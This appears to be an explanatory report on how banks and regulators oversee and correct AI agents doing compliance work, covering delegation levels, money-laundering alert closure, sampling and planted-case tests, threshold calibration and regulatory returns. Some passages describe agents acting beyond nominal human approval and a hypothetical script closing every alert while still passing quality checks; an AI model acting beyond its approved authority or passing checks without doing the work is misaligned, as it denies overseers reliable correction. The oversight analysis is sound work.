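# Human oversight and error correction when banks, insurers and regulators delegate decisions to AI

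## How an AI error becomes a compliance failure

Human oversight of AI in finance is how banks, insurers and their regulators find and correct the mistakes of AI systems that do part of their work. The law requires much of this work. A bank must send its supervisor accurate figures, show that the models behind its lending are sound, and tell the authorities when a customer's money looks criminal. A mistake in this work becomes a compliance failure when it breaches a legal or supervisory duty, such as when the bank files a false return or fails to send a required report. Until then, anyone who notices the mistake can still correct it. So a firm that wants to delegate such work to an AI system needs to know how often the system errs and how likely somebody is to notice in time.

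Most of the tasks at issue are reporting, validation or investigation. In reporting, a bank's finance staff fill in a periodic return on the capital the bank holds against losses, and a loan entered in the wrong row can make the bank look safer than it is. Validation is an independent check that a model is sound and fit for its use. For example, someone who did not build the bank's mortgage-scoring model runs it on past borrowers and checks whether the people it rated safe repaid. Insurers check claims similarly, comparing a repair bill with the policy and the damage. Investigation begins when monitoring software flags something odd, such as a café that deposits far more cash than its sales explain. An analyst then either closes the alert or files a suspicious activity report, which a financial firm must send to the authorities when it suspects crime.

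An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps and can use software tools as well as produce text. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) distinguishes agents from plain language models by four abilities. Agents break a goal into sub-tasks, call on outside tools and data, keep track of their progress between steps, and revise their plans partly on their own. A chatbot can summarise the café's file if an analyst pastes it in, but an agent can pull the transactions itself, look up the owner, compare the takings with those of similar cafés, draft the report and, if the bank has given it the right permissions, close the case.

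British financial firms already use AI agents widely, though mostly with limited autonomy. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, published a joint survey on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, and another 14% planned to within a year. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that the FCA also plans to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its own supervisory work.

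### Four levels of delegation

Han distinguishes four levels of authority that can be delegated to an agent: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. Two rows of Han's table, for money laundering and for credit, are roughly as follows.

| Level | Money-laundering alert | Credit application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assist | Retrieve evidence | Retrieve credit data |
| Recommend | Recommend what to do with the alert | Recommend terms |
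| Act with approval | Close or escalate the alert | Issue the approved terms |
| Act autonomously | Monitor and act | Approve, deny or price the loan |

In the café case, an agent that assists gathers the bank statements and leaves the analyst to assess them. An agent at the next level also makes a recommendation. It might advise the analyst to close the alert because the cash fits a busy summer season. An agent that acts with approval prepares the closure and carries it out once a person agrees. An autonomous agent monitors the accounts, decides which patterns matter and resolves them itself, so a person may never see the café's case.

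The model inside the agent can be identical in all four cases. Han argues that the evidence a firm needs to defend the result rises from case to case, because a bank whose agent denies a loan must later be able to explain the denial. Han defines the Verifiability Gap as the verification that the delegated authority requires minus the verification that the retained records allow, or zero if the records suffice. In one of Han's experiments on credit data, a routine model refresh opened this gap by moving an applicant's score by only 0.0092, which was enough to carry it across the lending threshold. An auditor who had only the refreshed model could not reproduce the original denial, and so could not check it properly.

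The third and fourth levels are hard to separate in practice. A manager might approve each closure individually, or might approve a rule in advance and let the agent close everything that fits it. DIGIT reports that 80% of the full-survey firms in the UK survey used agents for decision support, 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The categories overlap, and the 46% figure is hard to assign to a level because an agent that follows a preset rule may act thousands of times without anyone looking at a case. Even when a person approves each case, clicking "approve" without examining the file is only nominal review, and the agent is in effect acting autonomously, whatever the firm's policy calls it.

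A level of delegation also doesn't show whether anyone can undo the action. Safin and Balta (2026) make this point in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, which uses two five-step scales where Han uses a single four-step scale. The first measures how little a human is involved. The second measures what the agent can do, from reasoning over supplied text to writing in official records. Near the top of the second scale, they distinguish a pending case note, which a caseworker can amend before submission, from a completed filing, which takes a formal cancellation or an appeal to reverse. A human signature doesn't make the filing easier to withdraw. Safin and Balta also argue that higher autonomy gives people less opportunity to correct errors, so a designer who wants to raise it should narrow what the agent can do. By their account, an agent that scans new legislation all day and posts briefings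 to an internal page can run nearly unattended because it alters no official record. Other schemes divide actions more finely, including a 2026 certification proposal with twelve classes of agent action.

### Controls and the correction window

Banks had ways of catching errors long before they had AI agents. In *Internal Control* (2001), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US national bank regulator, defines internal control as the systems, policies, procedures and processes for safeguarding a bank's assets, limiting its risks and achieving its objectives. Accountants usually sort controls by when they work. Preventive controls stop a wrong action before it takes effect, such as a required approval, a limit on who can open a system, or a rule that no one person handles every stage of a transaction. Detective controls find errors afterwards, for example through reconciliation,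 which means comparing two sets of records that should agree. Corrective controls repair the damage and deal with the cause so that the error does not happen again.

The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller's *Strengthening New Jersey Agencies* (2026) follows one purchase through preventive, detective and corrective controls. A supervisor approves the order, which is the preventive control. Accounting staff then compare the order, the vendor's invoice and the record of what arrived, which is the detective control, and whatever they do about a mismatch is corrective. Because staff make this comparison after the order but before the agency pays, it can still prevent a bad payment. Whether a control counts as preventive therefore depends on which event is being considered.

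In compliance work, the event that matters is the breach of duty, and the correction window is the time between an error and that breach. In the reporting example, the window opens when a person or an agent puts the loan in the wrong row, and it closes when the bank submits the return. A reconciliation two days before submission is a detective control for the wrong entry and a preventive control for the false return. If an agent submits the return as soon as it finishes the draft, there is almost no time to correct the error.

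The other two tasks leave different amounts of time to correct an error. An agent that wrongly closes the café alert produces a false negative, a case it should have flagged but did not. There may be plenty of time left before a report is overdue, but the error goes unnoticed unless someone re-examines a sample of closed alerts. A flaw that a validator misses in a mortgage model does harm loan by loan for as long as the bank relies on the model. Finding an error also helps only if someone then acts on it. SUNY New Paltz's *Preventative and Detective Controls* includes both steps in its definition of detective controls, which detect errors that have already occurred and "assure their prompt correction".

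### The test that auditors already use

American auditors have applied a version of this test for years. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States, requires auditors to judge both a company's financial statements and its controls over them. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* classes a control as deficient if its design or operation does not allow staff, in the normal course of their work, to prevent or detect misstatements "on a timely basis". The deficiency is a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will get through undetected. One material weakness is enough for the auditor to conclude that internal control is not effective.

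Several details of the standard also apply well to AI agents. Auditors rate a deficiency by the misstatements it could plausibly let through, even if none has happened yet, so a firm cannot defend a weak check on its agent by pointing to a clean record. An auditor must test a control directly and may not infer that it works from the absence of errors found by other means. A well-designed control can still fail in operation if the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do it well, as happens in much nominal review. The auditor's own procedures are not part of the company's internal control, which suggests that a bank should not count its supervisor's detection of errors as part of its own controls.

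PCAOB rules on internal control are an imperfect fit here because they concern financial statements, while suspicious activity reports and capital returns fall under other laws with their own deadlines. The standard's definitions also don't specify how many days count as "timely." For a compliance task, the natural reading is that a check is timely if it finds the error early enough to fix it before the correction window closes.

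### Counting the failures

A short formula puts these pieces together:

expected compliance failures = N × e × (1 − d × c)

If an agent makes N decisions and gets a share e of them wrong, it makes N × e errors. The chance that someone detects an error in time is d, and the chance that a detected error can still be corrected is c. An error does no harm to compliance only if it is detected in time and can still be corrected, which has probability d × c. The remaining share of errors, 1 − d × c, harms compliance.

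Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 200 errors. If the firm's checks detect 90% of the errors in time (d) and staff can still correct 95% of those (c), then d × c is 0.855, and the remaining 14.5% of errors become 29 compliance failures. Now suppose the firm buys an agent that errs half as often, but relaxes its checks so that they detect only half of the errors. Then d × c is 0.475, and about 52 of the 100 errors become failures. The firm breaches its duties nearly twice as often, even though the agent makes half as many errors. In this example, the better agent reduces failures only if the checks detect more than about 75% of errors.

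Detection could plausibly drop in this way. People who rarely see a machine err may stop looking hard, a tendency known as automation bias, and a firm may cut its reviewers because the new system is so good. Accuracy alone therefore does not determine how much autonomy is safe. The exception is an irreversible action, meaning one that is impossible to undo or can be undone only at high legal or financial cost. For such actions, c is close to zero for any error found afterwards, so later checks achieve almost nothing and the firm has to rely on accuracy and on checks made beforehand.

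The timing of a check can matter as much as its quality. Suppose reviewers still detect 90% of the first agent's errors, but their review moves from a week before the deadline to the last afternoon. By then, staff at the branch that supplied the bad data have gone home. If the reviewers can now correct only 30% of the errors they find, failures rise from 29 to 146.

Of the four quantities, d is probably the one firms know least about, because undetected errors do not appear in any log. To estimate it, someone has to redo a sample of the cases that passed, or plant known errors and count how many the reviewers find. DIGIT reports that 94% of the full-survey firms in Britain had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring and around half reported periodic reviews of their systems. Few firms without such checks are likely to be able to estimate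 d.

The formula counts every failure equally, although failing to report a money launderer is much more serious than a trivial slip in a return. A firm can correct for this by doing the calculation separately for each type of error and weighting the results by severity, but the weights are a matter of judgement. The formula also doesn't account for the possibility that detection may be worst for the most serious errors, because launderers try to make their transactions look ordinary.

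The second omission is that errors can occur together. If the 200 errors in the first example are unrelated, the number of failures will usually be between 18 and 40. Suppose instead that one misread rule causes all 200, and that staff fix every error if the firm's checks expose the misreading and none if they don't. With the same 14.5% chance of a miss, the average is still 29 failures, but the actual number is either zero or 200.

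Errors can plausibly share a cause. Han points out that a model supplier can change an agent's behaviour with an update that the bank did not ask for, and DIGIT reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms in the UK survey classed as highly material. Errors can also share a cause across the market, a risk that a firm will miss if it counts only its own errors. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. It warned that this could amplify volatility and strains on liquidity, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

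### Who answers for a delegated decision

However much a firm delegates to AI, the firm and its senior managers remain answerable for the outcome. The FCA restated this in November 2026. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that they are responsible for compliance whether the firm built the AI system or bought it, and that the FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks follow and which controls those risks require. This accountability rests on the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, under which named individuals answer for defined areas of a firm's business and must be able to show that they took reasonable steps. The consultants Finn, Stringer and Nakvi note in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the regime has never required these individuals to do all the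 work personally. A manager may delegate the closing of alerts to an AI agent, as to a junior analyst, but still has to answer for the closures.

It is much less clear what counts as reasonable steps when the delegate is an AI agent. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that managers have had nothing specific to AI, only generic guidance and enforcement cases mostly decided before AI was in use. It thinks the old cases on IT system rollouts provide part of the answer. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators' "wait-and-see" approach and recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of accountability and assurance it expects (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

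## Investigating money-laundering alerts at banks

US bank examiners use a manual from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) to judge how a bank handles alerts under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), the main American law against money laundering. Federal banking regulators coordinate their standards through the FFIEC. Its *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* divides the work into five parts: identifying unusual activity, managing the alerts, deciding whether to report, filing the report, and watching for continuing activity.

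### From alert to report

Many alerts come from transaction-monitoring software. Simpler systems apply rules, such as flagging cash deposits above a fixed sum, while adaptive ones compare a customer's activity with its own past or with that of similar customers. Both can miss suspicious activity. The FFIEC gives the example of a filter that flags only more than $10,000 of cash in a day. US banks must report cash transactions above that amount, so people who want to avoid the report split their money into smaller deposits, a practice called structuring, which the filter doesn't catch. Comparing a customer with its past fails if that past was already odd. For example, a check-cashing business normally withdraws cash to pay its customers. If one has always deposited large sums instead, software that uses only that firm's history will treat another large deposit as normal. An agent that sorts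 alerts can't catch either problem, because neither produces an alert.

An analyst first triages the alerts, quickly closing those with an obvious innocent explanation. An investigator takes the rest, pulls the account records and whatever else the bank knows about the customer, searches outside sources, and writes up a conclusion and recommendation. One person or a committee then makes the final decision on whether to report the activity.

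The Treasury regulation *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR) requires a bank to report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose and no reasonable explanation. The bank doesn't have to establish that anyone committed a crime, which is a job for law enforcement.

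This process checks escalations much more thoroughly than closures. If an analyst or an agent escalates the café by mistake, an investigator reads the file and will probably see the error, and the decision maker gets another chance to see it. The mistake costs a few hours. If the analyst closes the alert by mistake, the file goes to nobody, so the chance of timely detection (d in the earlier formula) is close to zero unless the bank goes looking. Nobody outside the bank is likely to help. A launderer won't complain about a closed alert, and the police don't know that it existed. (The opposite error lacks an outside check too, since the law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them, and an innocent café owner can't contest a report that nobody may mention.)

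### When the 30 days begin

As of August 2026, a US bank must file a suspicious activity report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may be a basis for filing. If it has no suspect on the date of detection, it may take up to 30 more days to identify one, for a maximum of 60. For urgent matters such as a laundering scheme in progress, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

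According to the FFIEC, the 30-day filing period begins only when someone has conducted an appropriate review and determined that the transaction is suspicious. An alert alone is not enough, because software also flags plenty of legitimate events, such as an inheritance or the sale of a house. The review has no fixed time limit but should take a "reasonable period of time", which depends on the facts of the case and the bank's procedures. An alert can therefore wait three weeks in a queue without using any of the 30 days, although a bank that lets its queue grow will have trouble showing that the delay is reasonable.

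AI agents make this starting point harder to identify. Suppose an agent reads the café's file on a Monday, notes that the takings are three times those of similar cafés, and recommends a review. An analyst opens the file two weeks later and agrees. The regulation refers to detection "by the bank" and doesn't address software that writes out grounds for suspicion, so a cautious bank would count from the day of the agent's recommendation.

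If the agent wrongly closes the café's alert, it is unclear when the bank's reporting deadline starts to run. On a narrow reading it never does, because nobody at the bank has determined that anything is suspicious. But the duty to report also covers what a bank has "reason to suspect", and the facts in the file may have met that standard from the start. If so, the report is already overdue when someone reopens the case three months later. A bank therefore can't safely assume it still has time to correct the mistake.

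Someone who reopens the case will want to know why the agent closed it. Under the FFIEC manual, banks should document decisions not to file a report, but the manual also refers examiners to newer guidance from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives the reports. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the banking regulators, states that banks have no such duty and that a short statement will usually do if a bank chooses to write one. This spares human analysts paperwork, but an agent can write out its reasons with almost no effort, so a bank that uses one has little to gain from omitting them. The reasons may still mislead because, as Han points out, a plausible explanation may not reflect the process that produced the decision.

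### What banks let their agents do

First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), a Nebraska bank with $34.6 billion in assets, is one of the few banks to discuss its AI agents publicly. *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) reports the bank's claim that the agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts. *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, published by the agents' supplier, Nasdaq Verafin, describes a narrower use. It lists two agents, and neither does the same job as investigating suspicious cash at a business such as a café. One works on sanctions alerts, which arise when a name resembles one on a list of people and firms that banks may not deal with. The other helps with enhanced due diligence, the deeper check that banks make on high-risk customers.

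Both agents are presented as operating at the "recommend" level. The sanctions agent marks each alert "Acknowledge" or "Review", summarises the evidence, such as a mismatched date of birth, and fills in the documentation. Yet Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic AI Ushering in a New Era for Sanctions Compliance* (2025) also describes the agent as "handling most alerts on its own". Both descriptions can be true if analysts accept the alerts marked "Acknowledge" without opening them, which would make the human step nominal review.

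Nearly all the published results concern time. FNBO reports a 50% cut in the time it spends on due diligence and sanctions alerts. An unnamed credit union with $20 billion in assets reports the same cut for its alert reviews. In a June announcement, Nasdaq Verafin (2026) reported a reduction in sanctions workload of "up to" 90%, which describes its best customer and may not be typical. It also said that more than 650 institutions had adopted its agents. FNBO uses a tool from another supplier, Pindrop, for fraud cases. Pindrop's *How Fraud Assist Brought AI Efficiency to FNBO's Fraud Case Investigation* reports that the tool saves 11 to 13 minutes per case, or 35–40%, which implies that a case previously took about half an hour. Pindrop also reports a 50% improvement in "decision accuracy", which could mean that accuracy rose from 60% to 90% or that errors fell by half.

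These savings are probably real, and staff are well placed to notice them. But a bank needs to know how many suspicious cases the agent lets through, and time savings don't measure that, since closing every alert unread would save even more time. In one relevant statement, on Nasdaq Verafin's product page *Agentic AI Workforce*, David Dawson, who runs FNBO's anti-money-laundering compliance, says that in quality assurance the agents "identify 100% of cases requiring further review".

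That is the right kind of measure, but how much it shows depends on the number of cases, which Dawson's statement doesn't give. If the bank's checks covered ten cases that needed review, an agent that finds only 74% of them on average would still score ten out of ten about one time in 20. With 300 cases, a perfect score would rule out a detection rate much below 99%. It also matters whether the quality-assurance staff reopened files that the agents had marked as harmless, because any missed cases would be among them.

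The supplier is now giving its agents more autonomy. In June it announced an agent for money-laundering alerts, starting with structuring, and a feature called auto-dispositioning, which lets agents close alerts they judge to be false positives and pass on only the rest. The company expected to release both in the third quarter of 2026 and now offers them on its product page. Each bank chooses how much its agents may close without a person.

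### Filing automatically and closing automatically

Structuring was also the first area in which an American regulator considered in some detail whether to take people out of the process. In 2019 an unnamed bank asked whether it could file structuring reports directly from its alerts, without manual investigation. Software would fill in the form and write the narrative. The regulator, the OCC, agreed with conditions in *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019).

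The bank itself proposed most of the conditions. The process would cover only US consumer accounts and a small set of predefined patterns. Before filing, the software would send an alert to a human investigator if the customer had an earlier suspicious activity report, if another type of alert was present, or if the customer had recently sent wires to, or received them from, certain high-risk countries. After filing, staff would manually review the old and new transactions if the police requested the underlying data or a new alert appeared within 90 days. They would also check a sample of the filed reports by hand and amend any deficient ones.

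The OCC accepted this because identifying structuring takes comparatively little judgement. A series of cash deposits just under the reporting threshold is an objective reason for suspicion, whereas a person may need to decide whether a change in a customer's usual behaviour means anything. The OCC refused to promise leniency if the system went wrong, and warned that automating any filing process could leave suspicious activity unreported because nobody would take the closer look that might reveal it.

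The 2019 proposal and auto-dispositioning both remove the analyst from alerts about structuring, but their errors have different consequences. When the 2019 system makes an error, the authorities typically receive an unnecessary or incomplete report. The bank can amend it later, and federal law generally protects banks from being sued over their reports (although the OCC left open whether this protection covered automated ones). If an agent wrongly closes an alert, there is no report to amend. The OCC's reasoning about filing therefore gives only limited support to automatic closure.

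The October 2025 guidance makes closing an alert somewhat easier to defend. FinCEN and the banking regulators stated that deposits near $10,000 don't require a report unless the bank has some reason to think the customer meant to evade the rules. They added that this doesn't conflict with the 2019 letter. So an agent may properly close many structuring alerts, but it has to infer the customer's intention from a list of deposits, which is harder than matching a pattern.

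The same guidance removed a possible second chance to find mistakes. Many banks had believed they had to review a customer again after filing a report, typically after 90 days. FinCEN says they don't have to, provided their general monitoring is reasonably designed to detect further activity.

Under the FFIEC manual, examiners should not criticise a bank that followed a sound process and decided against filing a report, unless the failure to file is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. This gives the bank some protection when a human analyst misjudges one alert, but is unlikely to protect it when an AI agent makes the same misjudgement in every similar file. In the 2019 letter, the OCC wrote that a bank whose system materially fails to identify structuring could breach both the reporting and compliance programme rules.

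### What 300 clean files can prove

Suppose a bank draws a random sample of 300 alerts that its AI agent closed, and experienced investigators agree with every closure. If a share p of all closures is wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct closures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the closures are wrong.

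If suspicious alerts are rare, a system that catches none of them can still pass this test. Suppose that 1 closed alert in 1,000 is truly suspicious, and that the "agent" is a script that closes every alert. The script passes if all 300 sampled files are clean, which happens with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. The 1% bound is still correct, since only 0.1% of the script's closures are wrong. But the bank needs to know what share of the suspicious alerts its system closes, and for the script this is 100%.

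A larger sample helps but has a drawback. The table shows the chance of finding no error in the sample, both for the script and for a good agent. The good agent escalates 90% of suspicious alerts, so only about 1 in 10,000 of its closures is wrong.

| Closed alerts reopened | Good agent | Script that closes everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 at random | 97% | 74% |
| 3,000 at random | 74% | 5% |
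| 300, of which 200 from a high-risk group | 55% | 0.2% |

The two systems are hard to tell apart in a review of 300 random files. The script almost always fails a review of 3,000, but at 20 minutes a file that review takes 1,000 hours, more than half of an analyst's working year. A bank that has just halved its research time could spare those hours.

All these figures assume that the investigators recognise every suspicious file they review. If they miss three in ten, the script's chance of passing the 300-file test rises from 74% to 81%.

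### Looking where the missed cases are likely to be

The last row of the table shows the effect of a stratified sample, in which the bank divides its closed alerts into groups by risk and samples some groups more heavily. In the example, the script has closed 100,000 alerts, of which 100 are suspicious, and 60 of those belong to a group of 2,000 alerts about high-risk customers. A random sample of 300 would include about six alerts from that group. If the bank takes 200 from it instead, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of the 60 suspicious alerts.

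The good agent's sample also contains at least one error almost half the time, so "no errors" is the wrong standard. It is better to estimate how many cases the agent missed in each group. If the investigators find six suspicious files among the 200, the group of 2,000 probably contains about 60.

The FFIEC already tells US examiners to choose files based on factors such as weaknesses in the bank's monitoring systems and the risk of its products and customers. But this method depends on knowing where the risk lies. A launderer who looks like an ordinary customer ends up in the low-risk group, where the bank samples least, so a bank should also keep drawing some files at random from all its files.

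Another remedy is to plant known cases. The bank puts known suspicious alerts into the agent's ordinary queue and counts how many the agent escalates. This measures the missing quantity directly and needs far fewer files. If an agent escalates all of 60 planted cases, the bank can say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of cases like them. The script that closes every alert would fail on the first planted case. A 2026 certification proposal would also use planted errors to test human reviewers. The main limitation is that the result covers only cases like the planted ones, and staff can plant only schemes that they know or can imagine. Staff must also remove the planted cases before a report goes out, or the bank will file a false one.

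Old alerts that led to reports are a more realistic source of tests. A bank can cut each file back to what it contained on the day of the alert, give it to the agent and see whether the agent escalates it. These tests include only cases that somebody caught, so an agent may do well on them and still miss the same kinds of cases that earlier analysts missed. A report also records a suspicion rather than confirmed laundering, and the bank may never learn whether the suspicion was right.

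These tests need repeating whenever the system changes. Han points out that changing the order of the agents in a workflow, or the information each receives, can change financial decisions even though the underlying model is the same. Drawing on experiments with credit applications, Han also warns that a system could reproduce its decisions perfectly and yet have lost the ability to distinguish between applicants. The script that closes everything is similarly consistent but cannot distinguish between alerts. Although Han's experiments concerned credit, not laundering, they suggest that a test set for alerts should mix suspicious and innocent cases and require the agent to tell them apart.

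### Setting a threshold for automatic closure

An agent that closes alerts by itself usually needs a threshold. Suppose it scores each alert from 0 to 100 for how suspicious it looks, and closes every alert that scores below the threshold. A higher threshold saves more work but misses more launderers. The bank could pick a threshold that seems sensible, or calculate one from the share of suspicious alerts it is willing to miss.

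A statistical method called conformal risk control does the latter. The bank collects n past alerts that investigators found to be suspicious and has the agent score them. For any threshold, it counts the number k that the agent would have closed. If the bank will tolerate a miss rate of α, it may use the highest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 500 past cases and a tolerance of 2%, k can be at most 9. The bank therefore raises the threshold as far as it can without the agent closing more than nine of the 500. The added 1 is a safety margin that counts the next, unseen case as a miss. This margin matters most when there are few cases. With fewer than 49 past cases, even a threshold that missed none of them would not satisfy a 2% limit, so the method would not allow any automatic closures. For a limit of 0.1%, the bank needs at least 999 cases.

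The full method also works when some errors are more serious than others. The bank can assign a larger loss to missing a terrorist's account than to missing a small tax evader's, and the method then limits the average loss instead of the miss rate. The losses must have a maximum and must never grow when the threshold becomes more cautious.

The bank has to calculate the rate of wrong closures among suspicious alerts alone. If it divides by all alerts instead, and only 1 alert in 1,000 is suspicious, it could close every alert and have an error rate of just 0.1%, which is within a 1% limit.

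Even when calculated correctly, the 2% miss rate is only an average, so the agent could miss 1% of structuring cases and 20% of some rarer scheme. The guarantee also depends on future suspicious alerts coming from the same mix as past ones, and launderers have a reason to change that mix. They can open several accounts, try different patterns, see which ones lead the bank to ask questions, and use the others to move their money. If 40% of new suspicious alerts follow a pattern that the agent scores as harmless, the miss rate rises from 2% to about 41%, but the calculation on the old 500 cases will still give 2%.

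Automatic closure makes this harder to notice, because investigators no longer see the alerts below the threshold. The next set of confirmed cases will therefore contain few examples of the new pattern, and a recalibration on that set may look excellent. Some versions of the method adjust the threshold as errors come in, but someone still has to discover the errors. The best protection is probably to send a random share of the low-scoring alerts to investigators permanently and recalibrate on what they find. This takes up some of the time the agent saved, but it also means that launderers can never be sure a pattern will escape investigation.

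### bunq against the Dutch central bank

A European court has considered how far a supervisor can object when a bank replaces a traditional check with an automated one. Dutch law requires banks to establish the purpose and nature of their relationship with each customer, which traditionally means asking new customers what they want the account for. The app-based Dutch bank bunq relied instead on customer data and automated monitoring of later transactions. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank and banking supervisor, considered this inadequate and instructed bunq to change its methods.

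DNB's *Bestuurlijke boete Wwft bunq B.V*, a later decision on a fine, traces the dispute from a letter of February 2019 through two DNB decisions and a judgment in Rotterdam to the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal's ruling on 18 October 2022. According to Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*, bunq won on its method of establishing the purpose and nature of customer relationships, but remained bound by the other two parts of DNB's instruction. One of bunq's failures was that its systems for recognising politically exposed persons did not meet the legal standard. Banks must identify these people, who include ministers and their close relatives, because of the risk of corruption.

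The burden of proof lay with the supervisor. In DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022), the central bank noted that the tribunal considered several breaches proved, including failures to investigate the source of a customer's money and to establish who ultimately owned a business customer. The tribunal found a number of other alleged breaches insufficiently substantiated. A supervisor who objects to an automated method therefore has to show that it falls short of what the law requires, not just that it departs from usual practice. The ruling did not establish how well bunq's software caught launderers, so the bank still has to find that out itself.

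The two sides also disputed earlier fines, which the Rotterdam court reduced in August 2023. In a telephone call that September, each said it would rather focus on the future and wouldn't appeal if the other didn't.

In May 2025 DNB imposed a new fine of €2.6 million on bunq, which it announced in *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025). This one concerned bunq's handling of alerts between January 2021 and May 2022. DNB had examined four high-risk customer files and concluded that bunq had not sufficiently followed up the alerts in them, according to Payment Expert's *DNB fines bunq $3 million for AML monitoring failures* (2025). bunq objected, arguing that it uses advanced technology and had since strengthened its systems. DNB rejected the objection that October in the 93-page *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025).

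In these files, bunq's monitoring did raise alerts. bunq failed afterwards, when it handled them, a stage that banks are now starting to delegate to AI agents. DNB again had the burden of proof, but four files were enough to meet it. A bank that closes alerts automatically has to find such files among many thousands before its supervisor does. DNB imposed the fine three years after the end of the period it had examined.

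## Preparing and checking regulatory returns

A regulatory return is a set of figures that a bank or insurer must send its supervisor, usually on a fixed form and by a fixed date. Several people and programs check a return before it leaves the bank, whereas a wrongly closed alert may never be checked again. Staff also know in advance how long they have to correct a return. American banks, for example, file a quarterly Call Report on their balance sheet, income and capital, and most have 30 days after the quarter ends to submit it.

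### From a loan record to a filed form

Suppose a bank has lent $200,000 against a house. In March the borrower loses her job, and the bank lowers her payments. American capital rules, somewhat simplified, count an ordinary sound mortgage at 50% of its value and most mortgages with modified terms at 100%. The bank's risk-weighted assets are the sum of these weighted amounts for everything it owns, and its capital must be at least a certain percentage of that sum. The loan added $100,000 to the sum in December and should add $200,000 in March.

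A loan officer records a loan's new terms in the lending system. Overnight, software copies the record into a database of all the bank's loans. A mapping rule then assigns each loan to a row of the return, and software adds up the rows and fills in a draft. An AI agent could do any of this work, but it probably saves the most effort on the mapping, because writing the rules means turning pages of regulation into instructions for sorting loans.

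Staff then reconcile the draft with the general ledger, the bank's main accounting record. Validation rules check that columns add up, dates have the right format, and amounts that appear in two places match. Staff also compare each row with the previous quarter and investigate large changes. A second person reviews the draft, the chief financial officer signs it, and two or three directors attest to it. The system that collects Call Reports also runs its own validation rules. It rejects returns that break some of these rules and requires a written explanation for returns that break others.

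The supervisor may still query a figure after the bank submits its return. The bank can then correct the figure in an amended return, but it has already filed a false one. US law allows fines on a national bank for each day that false information goes uncorrected. The lowest tier of fines applies to inadvertent errors at banks whose procedures were reasonably designed to avoid them. A late correction therefore still limits the fine, and good checks can reduce it even when they miss an error.

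The table shows how the checks would probably deal with three errors.

| Check | $8m typed as $80m | Overnight copy drops 40 loans | Modified mortgages counted at 50% every quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconciliation with the ledger | Finds it | Finds it | Misses it, because total lending is right |
| Validation rules | Find it if a column no longer adds up | Miss it | Miss it |
| Comparison with last quarter | Finds it | May miss it | Finds it in the first quarter at most |
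| Second person's review | Probably finds it | May miss it | Finds it only if the reviewer goes back to the rule |
| Supervisor's query | Probably finds it | Probably misses it | Probably misses it |

### A mistake that repeats every quarter

The last column is the most worrying for a bank that delegates the mapping. Suppose the agent overlooked the condition about modified terms, and the bank has 500 such mortgages of $200,000 each. They should add $100 million to its risk-weighted assets but add only $50 million. If the bank has $500 million of capital and its true risk-weighted assets are $5 billion, its capital ratio is 10% but the return shows 10.1%, a difference too small for anyone to query.

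The only good opportunity to catch the mistake by comparing the return with the previous quarter's is when the agent takes over from staff who applied the rule correctly, because $100 million of loans then moves from one row to another. The bank is more likely to catch it if its staff and the agent both prepare the return for a quarter or two and someone examines every loan that they place differently. This doesn't help if the staff also misread the rule, or if the agent worked out its mapping from their old returns. When someone later corrects the mistake, the comparison will flag the correct figure as suspicious.

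A reviewer can find the error with fairly little work by checking the treatment of a few loans of each type against the text of the rule. The mistake affects every modified mortgage, so it will show up in the first one sampled, whereas a bank may have to reopen thousands of closed alerts to find one that matters. But the reviewer has to read the regulation itself, because one who works from the agent's summary will probably repeat the agent's misreading.

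### Letting an agent draft but not file

Safin and Balta's distinction between a pending note and a completed filing applies to regulatory returns. An agent that can fill in a draft return needs only one more software call to submit it. The bank can let the agent refill the draft autonomously, even every night, because staff can discard anything wrong, but it should let the agent file only with approval, if at all. A certification proposal from 2026 likewise treats regulatory filings as irreversible.

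Safin and Balta describe several ways to build this separation into a system. One is write staging, in which the agent writes to a provisional record that becomes official only after a separate step. If the official system has no draft mode, they suggest an external staging area from which a person starts the final step, though this adds some delay. For the Call Report, the agent would write only to the bank's own reporting software, and a named person in the finance department would send the return.

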